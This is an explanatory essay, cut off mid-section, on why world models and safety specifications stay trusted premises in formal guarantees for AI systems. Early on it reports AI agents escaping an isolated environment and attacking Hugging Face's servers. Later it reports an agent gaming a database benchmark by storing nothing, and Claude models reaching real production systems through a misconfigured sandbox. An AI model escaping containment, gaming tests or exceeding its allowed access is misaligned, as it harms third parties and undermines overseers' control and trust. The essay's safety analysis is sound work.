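# Why world models and safety specifications stay in the trusted base of AI guarantees

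## What a guarantee about an AI system consists of

A formal guarantee about an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system meets a stated safety requirement in every situation allowed by a mathematical description of its surroundings. Such proofs come from formal verification, a branch of computer science that uses logic to prove facts about programs rather than running them to see what happens. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, distributed systems and aircraft controllers in this way. Since about 2020, several research groups have proposed doing the same for AI systems that drive cars, manage data centres or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

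Proofs are appealing because they cover cases nobody has tried. A single working attack shows that a program has a security hole, but the claim that it has none concerns every possible input. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that no list of passed tests, however long, can settle that claim. Their example is an incident of July 2026, in which agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated environment that had passed its tests. The agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof that no way out existed would have covered untested escape routes too, but only within the description it started from, which somebody has to supply.

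### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program inside it, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of the logic. The rest of the software helps users find proofs and fills in routine steps. Nobody needs to trust that software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains.

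This lets people rely on proofs that no one has read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib, certified the proof on four grounds. Software established three of them: the code compiles, it proves the library's own version of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accept the derivation. For the fourth, experts in Lean and number theory vetted the formal statement and found that it expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

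In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) says that a proof assistant reduces the question of whether a proof is correct to two smaller ones: whether the formal statement matches the claim, and whether the kernel accepted the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns users that Lean checks only the second, which leaves a person to check that the statement matches the claim.

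Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example of how the first can go wrong. A careless author might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but it still compiles. Any attempted proof would fail, which would warn the author, but a statement that was true and not the one intended would give no such warning. There can also be far more to read. The same post discusses a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

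*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) states, "What the kernel certifies is a conditional," meaning that the conclusion holds if the hypotheses do. The hypotheses in pure mathematics concern objects such as numbers and functions, but a theorem about a machine that moves among people also depends on some hypotheses about its floors, brakes and sensors.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

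Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave names to the parts of such a theorem. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee, and three components together produce that guarantee:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of the system's environment, and of how the system's actions affect it.
- The **safety specification** is a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable.
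- The **verifier** is the procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For an AI system that screens DNA orders, the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and the specification would require the system to refuse sequences that could be used to make a pathogen. The verifier would have to show that the system's decisions meet that requirement under that world model.

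A guarantee needs a world model because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a verifier can establish only facts about inputs and outputs, for instance that a controller never commands a speed above 2 m/s. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications about outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt, and connecting a command to an injury requires an account of what the command does. The account need not be complete, and how much detail it requires depends on the specification and on where the system will work. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models and specifications on scales that run from none at all to extremely ambitious ones.

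In its simplest form the guarantee reads:

> For every behaviour of the system P that the world model M allows, the specification S holds.

In weaker forms of guarantee, a verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability that P violates S, or estimate that probability in a way that converges on the right value as computing time grows. The formal definition in the paper's appendix covers all of these forms. In that definition, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a system and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number from the system and the world model, not from the real world, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

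The definition uses a *set* of distributions to allow for nondeterminism, which in this field means that a model lists several possible next events without giving them probabilities, so a proof must cover them all. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behavior, which nobody can model both accurately and legibly. A model can still list what a pedestrian might do next (stop, walk on, turn back), and the verifier must then establish S for each possibility. This works only if the list is long enough, so their definition requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but the verifier cannot check whether it does.

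The three-part scheme has since spread. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas but notes that verifiable world models remain hard to build. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adapts the scheme to AI agents that act through software tools. Its world model describes only the changes that matter to a contract, and a requested operation runs only after the agent supplies a proof that passes a check. Even here, the guarantee depends on the model including every relevant change, including changes that come from outside.

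### A delivery robot

For example, suppose a delivery robot drives along a corridor at v = 2 m/s. When its sensor detects a person, the brakes engage after a reaction time of t = 0.2 s and then slow the robot at a = 2 m/s². The world model M contains these figures and the assumptions that people stand still and that the sensor detects them from at least 1.5 m away. The specification S requires that the moving robot never touch a detected person. The control program P applies the brakes whenever the sensor detects someone.

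During the reaction time the robot covers vt, and braking to a halt takes a further v²/(2a):

> stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.4 m + 1.0 m = 1.4 m

Since 1.4 m is less than 1.5 m, the robot always stops in time, so S holds for every behaviour that M allows. If M were nondeterministic and let the deceleration take any value from 2 to 3 m/s², the proof would have to cover the weakest braking, and the result would still be 1.4 m.

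Real proofs have the same structure. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the same braking term but also allows obstacles to move at any speed up to an assumed maximum V, so it adds the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot brakes. The theorem does not cover a cyclist moving faster than V.

If someone mops the corridor, the brakes achieve only a = 1 m/s² on the wet floor, and the stopping distance becomes 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 m. A robot that detects a person at 1.5 m is then still moving at about 1.3 m/s when it reaches them. The proof remains valid because it established what happens if the robot brakes at 2 m/s², so checking it again with the kernel would find no error.

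The wet floor is an example of a **model gap**, a difference between the world model and the real world that matters to safety. Every model leaves things out. M leaves out the colour of the walls, but this is not a model gap because the colour doesn't affect safety.

A guarantee can include doubt about the model as a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification will hold in reality. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is one thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from experience of corridors.

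The robot can also hurt someone on a dry floor, even if every figure in M is correct. S covers only *detected* persons. Suppose the sensor misses someone in dark clothing and the robot drives into them at full speed. S still holds, because the robot has touched no detected person. The engineer who wrote S presumably meant it to cover everybody. This difference between what the specification requires and what the people responsible want is a **specification gap**. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) used the term for the difference between what a specification brings about and what its writers intended. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call it the requirement gap.

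The obvious repair is to delete the word "detected" from the specification. The proof then fails, because nothing in M states that the sensor detects everyone. To restore the proof, the engineer must add that assumption to M, which turns the case of the person in dark clothing from a gap in the specification into a model gap. The repair is still worth making, because a laboratory can test a claim about a sensor, whereas the old wording hid the problem.

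Both gaps can also occur at once. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test with a program that stored nothing and regenerated the benchmark's predictable values as needed. The specification gap was that the requirements did not include storing whatever values clients supply. The model gap was that the test data were predictable, while real data are arbitrary. Fixing either gap would have left the other in place.

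### The trusted base

The **trusted base** is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold in reality but that the proof itself does not establish. Computer scientists often use the similar phrase "trusted computing base" more narrowly, for the kernel alone. According to Kang and Kim, an accepted safety proof makes a deployed system safe if the verifier is sound, the logical theory is consistent, the definitions are adequate, and the link to the world is adequate. The first two conditions concern the checking machinery, and the other two concern the premises, M and S.

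Engineers deal with the machinery by keeping it small and writing independent versions of it. A program that checks proofs can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and someone who has read those lines need not understand the proofs. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two independently written kernels accepted the entire exported proof, one of them in under half an hour.

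This approach came under strain in 2026 because AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's official kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the response, which included a public collection of checkers that now numbers 36. Lean now ships with four kernels besides the official one (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, and a translation into a second programming language guards against faults in the compiler. The proof still relies on the consistency of set theory and on the official kernel, which checked it. But a false theorem would get through all these programs only if they all failed on the same proof, and few engineering assumptions are as safe as the assumption that they won't.

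Nothing comparable exists for M and S. Even if thirty-six checkers accepted the robot's proof, the floor would still be wet, because no proof inside M can show that M fits the corridor. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which proposes a scheme for checking software that AI agents write, therefore leaves the specification to human approval and the model to evidence from the running system, and does not claim to close either gap. Testing relies on assumptions about the world as much as proof does, and testers are less likely to have written theirs down. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a million miles of safe driving supports a low accident rate only while conditions stay the same, and that other drivers may grow more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

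When a guarantee's proof has been well checked, the open question is how much engineers can reduce the need to trust M and S, how they can do so, and what people must still accept on other grounds.

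## Why a proof cannot vouch for its own premises

Improving the verifier does not reduce the need to trust the world model M and the safety specification S, because a proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises. Computer scientists and philosophers worked this out decades before anyone proposed guarantees for AI.

### What a correctness proof connects

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals were reflecting off the moon. The people assessing the threat thought an attack implausible, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody fired back. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that proving the station's programs correct would have prevented the false alarm, because the designers' model of the sky left out the moon.

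In Smith's account, software engineers first form a model of the problem. They then use its terms to write a specification, which describes the behaviour they want, and a program, which sets out how to produce it. A correctness proof shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. The specification and program both omit whatever the model omits, so Smith wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". A program for Thule, for example, could have matched its specification perfectly even if the model behind both had no moon.

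The delivery robot's proof is likewise identical on a dry day and a wet one, so someone still has to look at the floor.

Smith also held that every program depends on a model that distorts its subject. Ladkin (1996) rejected this in *Limiting Program Verification*, arguing that if engineers had access to the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled anything. They evidently can tell, at least sometimes, so they can also write what they observe directly into a specification. The statement that a bowl holds five oranges leaves out a great deal about the bowl without distorting it. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can know whether a premise is true. But engineers learn that there are five oranges by looking in the bowl, and a proof that assumes there are five provides no further evidence for it.

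In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. He argued that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. Critics objected in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. If they were right, both sides could accept that a proof covers the running machine only on the assumption that the machine carries out the program as described.

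Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson put that kind of assumption into a formula. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) they described the task of a software project as establishing

> S, K ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left together prove the one on its right. R is the requirement, a statement about the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on their paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. K is domain knowledge, meaning facts about the environment that hold whatever the software does. Their S describes only what the machine must do, so it is narrower than a safety specification. In the terms used so far, R is the safety specification and K belongs to the world model.

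Engineers prove requirement R by assuming K, but the formula does not prove K. Requirements engineers call such a derivation a satisfaction argument. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses satisfaction arguments together with the separate task of questioning assumptions.

### The landing at Warsaw

An aircraft accident shows how K can fail while everything else in the formula holds. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. After touchdown, an A320 slows using wing spoilers, which reduce lift, engine thrust reversers, and wheel brakes. Deploying the spoilers or reversers in flight could cause a crash, so the control system had to infer from its sensors whether the aircraft had landed.

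For the reversers, it used the shock absorbers in the two main landing gears. Each needed a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress. Written out as a satisfaction argument, the design runs like this:

> **Machine (S):** If the crew select the reversers, the reversers deploy exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed.
>
> **Domain knowledge (K):** Both shock absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the ground.
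>
> **Requirement (R):** If the crew select the reversers, the reversers deploy exactly when the aircraft is on the ground.

R follows from S and K in one step, and any proof checker would accept the inference. At Warsaw the right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the left gear touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. For those nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground but its left shock absorber was not compressed, so the reversers stayed shut, as S required.

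K includes the claim that compression implies being on the ground, which was true throughout and guarded against deploying the reversers in the air. It also includes the converse, that being on the ground implies compression, which was false. Wheel speeds above 72 knots at both main gears could trigger the spoilers without compression, but not while one set of wheels was still in the air. The wheel brakes also depended on wheel speed, and they began to work only about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

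It is unclear whether the false premise caused the crash. The official findings, quoted in Ladkin's *The X-31 and A320 Warsaw Crashes* (1996), list the crew's decisions in changing winds as the cause. They also cite design features that limited the use of the brakes and an operating manual with too little information about longer landing distances. The aircraft had crossed the start of the runway about 20 knots faster than recommended. Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear, calculated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that at such speeds the wings produced too much lift for the shock absorbers to compress. According to Ladkin, Leyman concluded that the aircraft would probably have overrun the runway even if its tyres had not skidded on the water.

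Leyman had a professional stake in the design, but the calculation supports the logical point. K was true only for landings near the recommended speed, so it was also a premise that the crew would land near that speed. Leyman thought designers could fairly rely on this, since no system can tolerate every misuse. That may be a reasonable way to divide responsibility between designers and pilots, but a proof that used K would still have depended on the pilots landing near the recommended speed.

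One repair would have been to let the switches trip at a lighter load. That would have made the missing half of K true more often, but a tripped switch would then have been weaker evidence that the aircraft was on the ground.

### A richer model moves the question

An engineer who doubts K can try to prove it from something more basic. The robot's world model M includes a braking deceleration of 2 m/s². A richer model, M′, might include the physics of tyres on floors, where deceleration under hard braking is at most the coefficient of friction times the acceleration of gravity. If M′ puts the coefficient at 0.21 or more, and the brakes can use all of that grip, the robot can slow at 0.21 × 9.8, or about 2.06 m/s². This proves the old premise, but the proof assumes that the coefficient never falls below 0.21, and water on the floor can halve it. A still richer model could derive friction from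 the chemistry of rubber and floor polish, but it would need premises about which polish is on the floor.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that reasoning inside a model M cannot establish that M represents every condition that matters, because that is a claim about what M leaves out. If M is expanded, somebody still has to check whether the expanded version fits reality. A formal specification of the real world would not help, because it would be another model. Models that AI systems learn from video or sensor data also have to be compared with reality. Even a complete physics would not supply every premise. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

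*Proof-Carrying Contracts* takes formalisation unusually far by including in its theorem a relation between an agent's records and the states of the world they correctly describe. The theorem assumes that the records stay correct while the agent's tools run (fidelity) and that every world state matching an acceptable record is safe (adequacy). Given these and four assumptions about the checking and the tools, it proves that the world stays safe for as long as the contract runs.

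For a simple payment ledger, adequacy follows by arithmetic, because actual spending never exceeds the recorded reservations, which never exceed the budget. But the "world" in this theorem is a mathematical set of configurations. If a bank charges a fee that the ledger does not record, fidelity fails and the theorem no longer applies.

Richer models are still useful because they can replace a vague premise with one that is easier to test. For example, a technician can measure friction with a simple instrument before the robot starts work, whereas finding out how quickly the robot brakes in an emergency takes a trial with the whole machine. However detailed a model becomes, it still rests on premises, so engineers stop adding detail when they have enough evidence for the premises that remain.

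### Intent has no master copy

The safety specification S has a similar problem. People check the world model M against the world, but they have to check S against what they want. Krentsel and colleagues observe that intent has no authoritative recorded form. Once somebody writes it down, the text is another specification, which may also be wrong.

Smith illustrates this with a program for factoring numbers. The specification says that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the code, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer amends the specification to exclude 1, and the next version may return −1 and −14. Both programs have valid proofs, and the programmer notices the errors only because they know what factoring is for.

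A specification for even an ordinary object can accept things it should reject and reject things it should accept. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. A cold plastic bag would meet the temperature clause, and so would a refrigerator that fired projectiles whenever someone opened the door. A good refrigerator would breach the clause if its owner put a working toaster inside. Human readers fill in the missing conditions from common sense, but a verifier applies only the conditions in the text.

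Krentsel and colleagues give several reasons why the people responsible for a system can't simply record a judgement on every possible case. People can often judge a particular case more easily than they can state the rule behind it. They also discover what they want by watching the system work. A manager, for example, may see the need for human approval only after an agent pays its first four-figure refund. And listing every relevant case would require a complete account of the conditions the system could meet, which would be a world model that leaves nothing out. Training a substitute judge on past decisions doesn't solve the problem, because it could match all of them and still differ from people on new cases.

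Intent is in one respect harder to determine than facts about the world, because there may be no settled fact about what an organisation wants, whereas a floor is wet or dry whatever anyone thinks. Smith describes a chain that begins with a public that wants peace. The president takes this to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and several steps later a technician writes code to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The code may do exactly what the technician's manager asked for, but whether it does what was intended depends on whose intention counts, which a proof cannot establish.

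### Where both gaps close

Krentsel and colleagues limit their claim to open and changing systems, and they give an 8-bit adder as an exception. Suppose the only requirement is that the adder output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of 8-bit inputs, and that every gate obeys its truth table. M can then represent all 65,536 input pairs and S can state the property exactly, so both gaps are closed for this property.

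The gaps close in the adder example because the intent is defined as one equation and the world as a set of truth tables. Both are normally uncertain. For a physical adder, Krentsel and colleagues say that timing, power consumption, heat tolerance and behaviour under faults would each require additions to M and S, and each addition could bring its own gaps.

Ladkin suggests keeping the proof valid for a physical machine by weakening the requirement to "either the hardware has failed or the sum is right". If a wrong sum appears, the machine's owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than the programmers. This helps find the fault, but it does not protect anyone who relied on the sum. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be "either the world model is wrong or the robot touches no detected person", which restates the original guarantee.

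Engineers can sometimes greatly narrow the gap between a specification and what they intend, but not close it. When they speed up an existing program, they can require the new version to behave exactly like the old one, so they don't have to reconstruct every requirement. Krentsel and colleagues consider this a real advantage over writing a system from scratch, but warn that the old program's defects then become part of the requirement.

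### Guarantees for every possible world

Another apparent escape is to have no world model. The highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models is a specification that must hold in *all* possible worlds, so it seems that no mistake about the world can matter.

Very few properties can be guaranteed in every possible world. For almost any action, there is a possible world in which it injures a person. For example, stopping a delivery robot could put it in the path of a runner. No controller could satisfy "nobody gets hurt" in every world, so the specification can only cover the system's own inputs and outputs, for instance "the program never commands a speed above 2 m/s". Even this holds only if the processor executes the program correctly, so the proof still depends on a small model of the hardware.

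Limiting the proof to claims about a system's own actions also makes safety depend more on the specification. Smith saw designers under pressure to specify systems by their internal actions, such as raising the voltage on a line, when what mattered was that missiles should launch only if an attack was real. A limit on commanded speed is easy to prove and needs little knowledge of the world, but someone must then judge whether the limit is enough to keep people safe, which requires the knowledge of corridors and pedestrians that the specification left out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the highest level of world model for parts such as sensors, but they do not expect it to work everywhere and accept weaker models for social phenomena.

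### Building the world to match the model

Engineers can also change the world to fit the model. The computer scientist Edward Lee distinguishes scientific models from engineering models by what people do when the model and the object don't match. A scientist revises a model that gets a planet's orbit wrong, whereas an engineer throws away a chip that departs from its design.

A proof about clocked Boolean logic carries over to a digital chip with little loss, because manufacturers go to great lengths to make circuits that behave like that logic. Krentsel and colleagues agree that precise definitions of a chip's inputs, states and interfaces substantially narrow the gap between the model and the chip. The definitions do not cover analogue effects or variation in manufacturing, and the chip matches the model only within certain limits of temperature and voltage. Manufacturers test their chips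 because checking a design does not establish that a particular chip conforms to it.

The robot's owner could do the same by laying a floor that grips when wet and putting up barriers against cyclists. M would then fit the corridor much better, but "the barriers are in place" would become one of its premises. The X-31, an experimental aircraft, crashed in California on 19 January 1995 after ice blocked an unheated tube that supplied air-pressure readings to its flight computer. According to Ladkin, the team had deliberately left the tube unheated and had not programmed the computer to cope with icing. Safety therefore depended on keeping the aircraft away from ice.

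AI developers test agents in isolated environments that they build to match a world model. Krentsel and colleagues describe a review of 141,006 test runs of Anthropic's Claude models. In three runs, the models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and got into the production systems of three organisations. Their instructions said they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The environment was supposed to be isolated, but nobody had checked that it was. Engineers can make much less of an environment match a world model when it includes other people, competitors or attackers.

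### Whether the framework only moves the problem

The three-part framework may seem to achieve little if somebody always has to trust its premises. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, makes this objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who presents a world model, a specification and a proof must still convince others that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen, but still recommends formal verification as one method among several.

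Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Threat modelling also relies on such beliefs, because a list of possible threats is an informal model that can leave one out. Smith criticised verification in *The Limits of Correctness* but agreed that attempting a proof forces people to spell out their model and often uncovers mistakes.

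They also argue that adequate world models must be possible, because the AI systems that worry them most would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to model. This argument carries less weight, because a guarantee needs the model to be right about every course of events the system may meet, while a planner needs it to be right about only one and can choose one that is easy to predict. An AI system's model might also be accurate but impossible for people to read.

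The reply rebuts the charge that formal guarantees have a special weakness, but it does not show that formal premises are worth the effort, which is the more practical half of Hatfield-Dodds's complaint. Proofs also carry a risk because they impress people. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a sound proof from bad premises "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". Settling the matter would require comparing how many dangerous assumptions each method exposes for the same effort.

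### How quickly doubt accumulates

Dalrymple and colleagues' other answer is to include the doubt in the guarantee. Their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, in which ε limits the chance of a model error at each of n steps, falls quickly over long runs. With ε at one in a million and n at one million,

> (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

so the guarantee supports only 37 per cent confidence. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To reach 99 per cent over the same run, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million.

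That figure needs a lot of evidence. By a standard statistical rule, ruling out a higher error rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million steps without a model error. At ten steps a second, this is nearly a year of continuous operation. Conditions would have to stay the same throughout, and someone would have to be able to notice every error. An attacker would invalidate the estimate by looking for situations in which the model is wrong.

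The formula also relies on the premise that the chance of an error at each step stays below ε, given that no earlier step went wrong. If ε limits only the unconditional chance of an error at each step, the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

The bound may also be much too pessimistic in practice. Errors tend to cluster, since a floor that is wet now will probably still be wet in a minute. If a given number of errors fall within a few bad hours, more runs have none. Many errors also do no harm, because a robot on a wet floor hits someone only if someone is there. The proof therefore supports a lower limit of 37 per cent, and the real chance of safe operation could be far higher. Proving a higher figure would require further assumptions about how errors cluster and how often they cause harm, and people would have to justify those from experience too.

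### What undecidability limits

Discussions of verification often also cite limits from mathematical logic. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal theory with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable.

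Under these theorems, no single verifier can give the right answer for every combination of P, M and S. Developers can often work around this, because they need a proof only for the system they want to deploy. They can design that system so that a proof is easy to find, and refuse to deploy it if they find none. Krentsel and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for cases in which a check passes a program that violates its requirements within the model. A sound proof rules out such cases for a fixed model and fixed requirements.

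We would need to trust M and S even without these limits. Suppose an oracle could instantly decide whether any program meets any specification in any model. It would approve the delivery robot, and the robot would still slide on the wet floor. Or suppose M allows only a finite number of positions and speeds. An ordinary program could then check every case without running into undecidability, but the robot would still slide.

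This argument differs from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, though the two can sound alike. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove that its own axioms do not contradict one another. But consistent axioms can still be false about the world, as the robot's world model is on a wet day.

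## Where verified systems have failed

Engineers have used verified systems long enough to see how false premises cause trouble in practice. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) sorts the failures into invalid proofs, wrong properties and false assumptions, which correspond to faults in the checking tools, the safety specification and the world model. Many verified programs also run alongside unverified code. That code is part of the environment the world model describes, so a bug in it makes the model false. Unverified code still deserves its own category because programmers can test and repair it like any other code.

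These categories overlap. For example, an informal proof about binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list, covered integers of unlimited size, but integers in many programming languages overflow when they grow too large. One could call this mismatch either a wrong property or a false assumption.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several computers to survive the loss of one. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement. By 2017 researchers had built three prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, with machine-checked proofs that their servers keep the copies consistent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in them by reading code and simulating network and disk failures. They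 found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in verification tools and two in specifications.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. Five of the 11 concerned communication, three concerned disk operations and three concerned limits on memory or message size. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, but the algorithm had been verified assuming a reliable network. If the network delivered an old update twice, a server applied it twice and could overwrite newer data. A user might then see the reply to a message but not the message itself. Chapar's developers correctly answered that consistency is guaranteed if the network matches their model, but UDP does not always match it, which makes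 this a model gap.

A bug in Verdi is harder to classify. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, another server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function that crashed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim-layer bugs because the software that runs the verified code supplies the memory.

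One of the specification bugs led to a disagreement about intent. Clients sometimes resend a request because they think the first copy got lost. IronFleet's server correctly carried out such requests only once, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of consistency did not include this property. The other specification bug was an assertion in a Chapar test program that repeated the condition of the branch it was in, so it could never fail.

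The most alarming tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier, not in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. This tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. As a result, the tool approved every program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

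Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Their explanation for the difference from verified systems is that a verified component can violate a proved property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it.

### A compiler and a compression library

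CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. It has a machine-checked proof that if it successfully compiles a C program that avoids operations the language leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code behaves as the source code requires. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed the faults found in CompCert and two variants of it, and none were in the verified parts.

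Most of the bugs were in the last stage, where unverified code expands the compiler's internal instructions and prints them as text. One variant printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which has the opposite meaning. The printed instruction was valid, so no later tool rejected it, and only tests with randomly generated programs exposed the error. Another bug, in copying blocks of memory, silently produced wrong code for four types of processor.

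Monniaux and Boulmé also describe errors in the compiler's model of the processor. Some processors offer a load instruction that returns 0 when the address is invalid. One variant's model applied this rule to any address outside the program's own blocks of memory. The real processor checks only whether the address lies in a valid page, a larger unit, so a read just past the end of a block could return leftover data. Developers could have proved an optimisation correct by assuming the result was 0, and the optimised program would have misbehaved.

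Similar errors affected the lists of registers (small stores inside the processor) that certain instructions overwrite. These errors apparently never led to wrong code, but again, someone could have added a faulty optimisation with a complete proof.

Coq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally trigger such a bug, fail to notice, and prove a false theorem about a compiler. They think academics give too much attention to such risks and too little to testing the code that prints instructions.

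A more recent case concerns lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is

> decompress(compress(data)) = data

for all data smaller than one gigabyte. In April 2026 the author of kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* removed the theorems and documentation and asked a Claude agent to find faults in what remained. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs.

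One failure came from a missing specification. No theorem covered lean-zip's archive parser, which used the file size stated in an archive's header without checking it. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which every compiled Lean program depends. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but a 64-bit processor does this sum modulo 2⁶⁴. If n is the largest possible value,

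> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read a far larger amount into them. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to that time.

The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the theorem than they seem. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even when nothing has been proved about the program. The unverified parser had no memory errors of its own either. The theorem alone also doesn't guarantee compression, because it would hold for a pair of functions that returned the data unchanged.

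### Attacks that the models left out

Most of the failures described so far were accidents. Security proofs face an additional difficulty because attackers look for whatever the model omits.

WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi connections, has separate mechanisms for agreeing on keys and for encrypting data, as Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains. A device, such as a laptop, and a router agree on keys through a four-message handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for the handshake, and other researchers proved the encryption secure.

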